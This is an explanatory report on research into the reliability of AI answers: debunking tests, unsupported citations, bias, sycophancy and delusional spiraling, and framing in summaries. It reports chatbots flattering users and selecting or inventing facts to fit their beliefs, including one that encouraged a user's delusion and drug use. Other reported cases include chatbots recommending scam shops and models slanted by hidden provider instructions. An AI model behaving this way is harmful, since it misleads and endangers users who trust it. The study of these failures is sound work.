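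Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

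This comparison is lenient toward search engines, because one sound link was enough for a pass even if a reader might never click it. It is also lenient toward chatbots, because an answer that mixes error and caution does not count as a complete failure. For example, when asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. The numbers are also small. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on at most 14 answers. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

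Commercial fakes are harder to catch because there may be no fact-check to find. In an experiment described by ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing firm Fractl placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine AI models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Only the newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company. Fractl supplied the search results, so the experiment tests how models choose among pages, not whether a fake company could get into real results.

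Planting false claims in the answers of AI systems that search the web may not be very hard. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes how Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium over a brand's official FAQ, and repeated the founder's name and the location given in the article. Ahrefs sells tools to marketers, who have an obvious interest in the subject, but a BBC journalist similarly got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater.

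Chatbots can cost shoppers money by recommending scam websites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi that covered about 151 brands. Podqi asked chatbots questions such as which websites were best for buying a brand, then checked the answers for sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. The problem was worst for smaller brands, and questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to turn up a risky site. The test doesn't show how many shoppers would have bought anything from these sites.

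### True pages, wrong answers

A model can find the right page and still get the answer wrong. Google's AI Overview answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the wrong river. Both examples come from a *New York Times* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

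The EBU study contains many similar cases. Gemini wrote that American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini also presented a joke from a satirical Radio France program as reporting. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact.

Old pages cause another kind of error. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. On another occasion, Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. An old page may have been accurate when it was published, so checking that it supports the answer doesn't catch the error.

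Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing affected 31% of the answers, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%, and some answers had more than one of these problems.

Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. Most of the difference came from sourcing. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to" with the broadcaster's name but didn't link to anything the broadcaster had published. The four assistants had similar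 rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22% of answers.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some products. These figures also describe 2025 systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and developers have since released much stronger models.

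More recent tests still find some of the same errors. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported asking AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. A chatbot may therefore fail to find or use a correction that has already been published. Fact-checkers' questions are harder than most, though, because they look for claims that mislead people.

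Full Fact's next test used more ordinary questions and produced better results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, a serious mistake for anyone checking what they are entitled to.

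### Links that don't support the sentence

A grounded answer is one whose cited sources support what it says. This is different from accuracy, since sources can be wrong or fail to support an answer that is true. The test behind the *New York Times* investigation measured both. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, the AI startup Oumi entered the 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, into Google. If no Overview appeared, it retried the search several times. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether each Overview was correct and its own model to check whether the linked pages supported each sentence.

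After Google upgraded the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, its accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but its answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

Other researchers have measured how often cited pages support the claims in AI Overviews, and found very different rates. Xu and colleagues split Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare them with the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues used a smaller program developed by Oumi on answers to 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

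| Questions put to Google | What the researchers counted | Share not supported |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, February 2026 | Correct Overviews with any unsupported information | 56% |
| Trending searches, March and April 2026 | Individual claims | 11% |
| Trending searches, March and April 2026 | Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58% |
| Health questions, September 2026 | Individual statements that had a citation | About 43% |

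Much of the gap between 56% and 11% comes from whether the researchers counted Overviews or individual claims. An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim leaves many Overviews with at least one unsupported claim. The result for trending searches is close to Oumi's when counted by Overview.

The health figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Xu and colleagues found that about 95% of health claims had support, the highest share for any topic, while Agnoli and colleagues put it at 57%. Agnoli and colleagues' questions were longer and more complicated, with a median of 31 words, because they came from a test designed for chatbots. Their program was also stricter than human readers, accepting 54 of 100 sampled statements where the readers accepted 67. The 57% is already corrected for this, but the correction is uncertain, and the true figure could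 plausibly be from 45% to 69%.

Some claims counted as unsupported may also have had support that the test missed. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every claim that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers collected them. However, cited pages directly contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For example, one Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

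A claim can be true even if the linked sources don't support it. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between how well the links supported an answer and how accurate or complete it was. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One possible explanation is that the model writes largely from memory and the system looks for matching links afterward. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no answers from the same model without search.

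In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. Anyone who opened the links could have noticed this, but few people open them. The EBU study also found invented web addresses, which lead nowhere, in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Norway's public broadcaster worried that readers who followed these links would think it had removed stories on controversial subjects.

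### Multiplying the error rate by all searches

Reports on Oumi's test used its 9% error rate to estimate how many of Google's AI Overviews are wrong. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that Overviews appear on half of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong.

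A sound estimate would divide searches into types and, for each type, multiply three numbers:

wrong Overviews = number of searches × share that show an Overview × share of those Overviews that are wrong

It would then add up the results. Oumi measured only the last number, and only for SimpleQA questions. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed in screening, so they are harder than most Google searches. Many searches, such as a shop's name, don't ask for a fact.

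The share of searches with an Overview also varies widely. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest, for an overall rate of 13.7%. Using 13.7% in Chandler's calculation cuts the total from 225 billion to about 62 billion. That is also a poor estimate, because the sample came from trending searches, which are unusual, and about half of them concerned sports. The error rate could also be higher than 9% for some searches. A SimpleQA question has one short answer, while the health Overviews averaged 283 words, which left many more chances for error. A better total would require a representative sample of real searches, including those that show no Overview.

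A Google spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that it doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that the AI models that graded the answers can make mistakes, and that Google can give different Overviews for the same search seconds apart. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 91%, but weaker reasons to doubt the improvement from 85%, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

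### Why the tests disagree

Published error rates for AI answers based on web searches range from a few percent to more than 90%, partly because researchers count different things as errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the chatbots' answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error.

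In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't give her a new false belief.

Even within one study, a more specific check can find more errors. Agnoli and colleagues found no factually incorrect information in 93% of the Overviews when they used a general criterion. But for some questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions contained the named claim. One such claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The specific check is probably more useful to patients, although it covers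 only questions where physicians expected a mistake.

Error rates also depend on the questions asked. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had changed as the news came in. In an earlier test, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Few people ask a chatbot to do this, so the result is better evidence about citation than about everyday answers.

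The products rank differently across these tests. Perplexity had the fewest answers with significant problems in the EBU study but the most with risky shops in Podqi's test, while Gemini had the most problem answers in the EBU study and the fewest with risky shops in Podqi's. The tests were more than a year apart, so changes in the products may explain some of the reversal. They also tested different skills, since citing a broadcaster properly is not the same as recognizing a fake shop.

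Whether people are better off with these systems depends on what they would have used instead. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". NPR compared AI answers with ordinary search results on the same false stories. Oumi didn't, and the two academic studies of AI Overviews compared the quality of the sources but didn't examine whether people would have found better answers by reading the ordinary results.

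## Bias in AI answers and agreement with the user

An error rate counts wrong answers but doesn't show whether the errors lean the same way. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error. If the true answer is a number θ and a system's answer is X, then

E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + Var(X)

where E stands for the average over many answers. The bias is the gap between the average answer and the truth, E[X] − θ, and the formula squares it. The variance, Var(X), measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average.

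Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk by 2 percentage points. A steady chatbot always gives the figure as 3 points, and an erratic one gives it as 1 or 3 with equal chance. Both have an average squared error of 1, but the steady chatbot's error is all bias and the erratic one's is all variance. Averaging 100 answers cuts the erratic chatbot's expected squared error to 0.01 but leaves the steady one's at 1.

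Bias in medical advice affects a population differently when it comes from one chatbot rather than many doctors. Some doctors prescribe drugs too readily and others too reluctantly, so their biases partly cancel out in the national total of prescriptions. A million patients who consult the same chatbot all get the same bias, and they won't discover it by comparing notes with a neighbor who asked that chatbot too.

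### Where a lean comes from

A model can learn a bias from its training data and amplify it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65% of the time.

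The network exaggerated the tilt because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point tilt, the tilt stayed at 3 points, but with random labels that had that tilt, it classified every group as sad. If the data contain no pattern to learn, a network makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer.

Human raters can add bias during post-training. A program called a reward model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) attributes any systematic bias in this model to the raters' own bias.

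The provider can also bias a model's answers with a few sentences of hidden instructions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding text in front of each user's message. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Even a provider that wants to avoid bias has to make choices because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, any writing assistant must select some examples and arguments over others.

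### How people take over a system's bias

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether bias affects people differently from random error. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Participants worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was right on average but gave widely varying answers. The second and third algorithms had the same average absolute error.

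On each trial, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Their estimates were 0.6 points too high when they worked alone and 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm (d = 0.28). This shift of about 2 points was small compared with the algorithm's 25-point bias. The scattered algorithm caused no significant shift. In a follow-up where 50 people saw only the biased algorithm, the shift averaged 5 points and grew with practice. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

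In the face task, people who saw the network's answers went from calling 50% of the groups sad to 61% by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant change. They changed their minds after 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's answers. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a human's, their influence shrank but didn't disappear.

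Glickman and Sharot then used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants saw sets of six faces, one from each of six combinations of race and sex, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After looking at the AI pictures, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

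People can also repeat an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labeled 50 of 60 samples correctly but mislabeled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

In the first experiment, 169 students misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples with the AI's help and 0.7 without it (d = 0.59). In the second, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. People who had used it made errors on 35% of the critical samples while it was on and 18% afterward, compared with about 5% for people who had never used it. The AI users also tended to sort new samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the direction of the AI's error. In the third experiment,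 the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off. Practicing without the AI first did not protect participants from its errors. In all, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

Vicente and Matute (2026) found the effect again in a larger experiment with 243 people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Error rates were 35% with the AI and 24% after it was switched off, compared with 4% and 6% in a group that never had it. A general warning that AI can be biased barely changed how often people followed it (32%). Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones after the AI was switched off (15%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

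The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but the 2026 experiment took only about 13 minutes. The participants were not doctors and had no other knowledge of the disease. These studies show that people readily learn a consistent error from a source that is usually right, but they don't show that a physician would still repeat a chatbot's bias when seeing patients a month later.

### Politically slanted chatbots

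People are better equipped to resist a chatbot's bias when the subject is politics. Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, discuss obscure political topics with one of three chatbots. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. Participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the discussion.

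Democrats discussing conservative causes had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift when they talked to the conservative chatbot instead of the neutral one. On liberal causes, the conservative chatbot multiplied those odds by about four for members of both parties. But in three of the eight comparisons, the slanted chatbot had no significant effect. Two of these involved the liberal chatbot and liberal causes, where the supposedly neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left.

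Participants also played a mayor dividing a budget. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion during this task.

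Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognized the slant. The researchers found no sign that recognizing it protected them, but caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a benefit. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), however, found that chatbots persuade people less when they seem biased. Both results may hold, because people who distrust a chatbot from the start may discount its arguments, while people who notice the slant later may already have been convinced.

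Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, and they gave their chatbots a much stronger slant than most products have. Their experiment shows what a provider could do with a few hidden sentences. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary chatbots, although *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people's attitudes also moved toward the stance of search summaries.

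### Why training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy can look balanced across all users, but it biases the answers any one user gets, and she can't remove that bias by asking again and averaging the answers.

Shapira and colleagues trace how training on human approval produces it. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model gives each answer a score such that a larger gap between two scores means a stronger preference. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers. In the idealized version,

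new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with her to one that corrects her in 60% of comparisons. In the most common type of reward model, the agreeing reply then gets a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies have this advantage, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of β. A model that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time would do so 39% of the time at β = 1 and 59% at β = 3, so a mild preference among raters can make agreement the model's usual behavior.

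By the same formula, training reduces sycophancy if raters reliably prefer corrections. If the model agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time to begin with, the rate at β = 3 is still just 3%. The problem should therefore be worst where the model is unsure. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favored agreement and that this shifted the models' behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement. OpenAI's explanation of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 fits this account.

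Estimates of chatbot sycophancy depend on how it is defined. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' views almost 50% more than other people do. A 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58% of medical and mathematical cases, but the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15% of them.

### A model of delusional spiraling

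Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses his case to introduce a mathematical model of how a chatbot's agreement could lead someone to such a belief. The researchers wanted to know whether even a perfectly logical user would be at risk.

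In the model, the user is unsure whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices a view. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she voices that view.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
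3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

A trusting user assumes that every report was picked honestly and at random. Each report that vaccines are dangerous therefore multiplies the odds she gives that view by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If she starts out undecided, she needs 12 more reports for the false view than against it to become 99% sure of it. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral if this happens within 100 rounds.

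Spirals almost never occurred in 10,000 simulated conversations with an honest chatbot, but they occurred in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one, because it confirmed whichever view the user happened to voice early on. Even at a sycophancy level of π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the honest chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled fewer trusting users, since its errors didn't follow their beliefs.

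Now suppose the chatbot may report only true facts but always picks the one that suits the user best. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point the other way, so it succeeds 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it reports a fact against safety only when it has nothing else, which happens (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If q is her probability that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report supports that view is

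0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At q = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as with an honest chatbot. But once q is above about 0.71, the next fact is more likely to push her away from the truth than toward it. If she starts undecided, she passes that point after only three more misleading headlines than accurate ones. She is misled even though everything she has heard is true, because she treats selected facts as a random sample.

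Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She spiraled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was obvious enough that she learned to discount it. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

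The result for the informed user is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A Bayesian who starts undecided and understands how the chatbot works becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The risk is large only for a user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues respond that even small risks matter with so many users, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

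The model also leaves out friends, newspapers and everything else that might correct the user during those 100 rounds. It therefore fits someone who has withdrawn into conversations with a chatbot better than someone who asks it an occasional question.

### What happens when people talk to agreeable chatbots

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how selected true examples affected 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In this kind of task, many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, an AI based on GPT-5.1 showed participants number sequences, and they stated their guess and how sure they were.

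| Sequences the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the standard chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The standard chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 learns almost nothing but feels more certain. When the chatbot was told to praise people but given no instructions about the sequences, 11.8% of them found the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery. Batista and Griffiths had no group that worked without AI, so their experiment can't show whether the standard chatbot left people worse off than working alone.

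Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group, and their results are much more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and finally decided.

The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas they should have moved further apart if sycophancy entrenches people. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people apart. The AI also made answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, in tasks that had a correct answer.

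A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the reply. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI less often were drawn together less. The experimenters also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as their standard one.

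Two people's views can converge without getting closer to the truth. In tasks without a correct answer, they may converge because each has heard a good objection, or because the chatbot has pulled both toward its own bias, the shared bias described at the start of this section. Measuring convergence alone can't rule out the second explanation.

Other trials have found harm, but mostly with chatbots that researchers had made more agreeable than usual. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the comparison was with an AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show how people would have behaved without AI. Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief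 chats with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but standard models had no effect on people's views of four polarized political issues.

The trials gave conflicting results on whether people want more flattery. Participants in Cheng's and Rathje's studies preferred the sycophantic chatbots, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This may be because people like some validation, and today's chatbots already give about as much as they want.

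A chatbot that disagrees with users can also change their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment with 83 people, 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33% for one that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. But this count does not include people who kept the same opinion and became too sure of it.

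Ordinary chatbots therefore seem unlikely to push most people to extremes in a short conversation about a single decision. None of these trials reproduced the long, isolated exchanges in which Torres and others formed their beliefs.

### False beliefs built together

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that people who routinely use AI to think, remember and tell the story of their lives can come to hallucinate with it. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and the tools they rely on, such as a notebook that serves as memory. The chatbot may introduce the error, or it may affirm and develop a false belief that the user brought to the conversation. Osler therefore thinks it is a mistake to see the chatbot only as a source of falsehoods.

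One of her examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot companion before breaking into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. Unlike a notebook, which would only have recorded his plans, a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and an apparent conversation partner. Osler calls this its "dual function". According to the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, she argues that it can make a false belief feel shared, and so more real.

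Her account shows how a chatbot can add to the belief itself, which the spiral model leaves out. In that model, the user starts with a fixed question and the chatbot only changes how sure the user is of the answer. In a real conversation, the chatbot can also add characters, motives and explanations that the user hadn't thought of.

A common objection to theories of distributed cognition is that influencing someone's thinking is not the same as being part of it. A flattering friend can encourage a person's delusion for years, but we would still say the delusion is that person's own. Chail's case might be fully explained in the same way, as a man with a false belief and a chatbot that encouraged it. Osler could reply that a chatbot can be part of someone's daily remembering and planning in a way that a friend isn't. That may be true of a few heavy users, but it doesn't settle where influence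 ends and shared thinking begins.

Osler accepts that fact-checking and less sycophancy would help. She is more worried that chatbots depend on users' own accounts of their lives and lack the experience of the world needed to know when to challenge them. But a counselor on a telephone helpline also has only the caller's account, and can still question a story that doesn't make sense.

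## How AI summaries and advice frame a question

A chatbot's wording can affect what a user decides even when all its facts are correct and it flatters nobody. It can frame a question in two ways. Equivalent framings express the same fact in different words, such as "200 of 600 patients survive" and "400 of 600 patients die", so anyone who hears one can work out the other. Emphasis framings differ in which true facts they mention and in what order. For example, one account of a strike may open with the workers' wages and another with the empty shops.

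If an equivalent framing changes someone's mind, the wording alone caused the change, because they learned nothing new. An emphasis framing, however, may have given them a new fact, and changing their mind may then be sensible.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example of equivalent framing is a 1981 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first program 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would.

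The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, as many as the safe program. Yet 72% of people chose the safe program when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about deaths. Since the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain, and people tend to play safe with gains. "Die" suggests a reference point of 600 living people, so deaths are losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found the effect reliable, though its size depends on the task's design.

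Risk figures can look equivalent when they aren't. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of an illness from 2% to 1%. A chatbot could say that the drug halves the risk or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point. The relative figure doesn't show the starting risk, and neither does the absolute one, because a one-point fall could also be from 50% to 49%. A reader needs both statements to work out that the starting risk was 2%, the only number that falls by one point when halved.

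A chatbot could also report the same results as the share of people who stay well, which is 98% without the drug and 99% with it. In relative terms, the drug improves the chance of staying well by only about 1%. The chatbot can therefore describe the same drug as a 50% improvement or a 1% improvement without getting a number wrong.

### Summaries that change the tone of their source

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries change the tone of a text. They had language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's.

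The labels of the summaries and their source texts differed in 26.4% of cases. The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave 21.9% for four models. The figure rose because Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, whose summaries changed the label of about 27% of the reviews and 44% of the interviews.

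The first version also reports the direction of the changes. In the reviews, about two-thirds or more of each model's changes were toward neutral, most commonly from positive. In the interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in no more than 4% of any model's summaries.

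Some of these changes may be labeling errors. When GPT-4o-mini rated 500 products from their reviews, it matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of the sources and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed the tone. Three of the four original models had apparent tone changes in 14.5% to 16% of their review summaries. The errors are probably not independent, because GPT-4o-mini is likely to mislabel a confusing review and a faithful summary of it in the same way. But without labels from human readers, we can't tell how many of the changes are real.

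One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the researchers hadn't shown that a change of tone affects decisions. The researchers responded with an experiment on 70 people, who read about products such as headsets and radios. Some read neutral or negative reviews, and others read AI summaries that wrongly made such reviews sound positive. Participants chose to buy in 52% of cases after reading an original review and 84% after reading a summary, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more after a summary.

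UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. The relative increase is about 62%.

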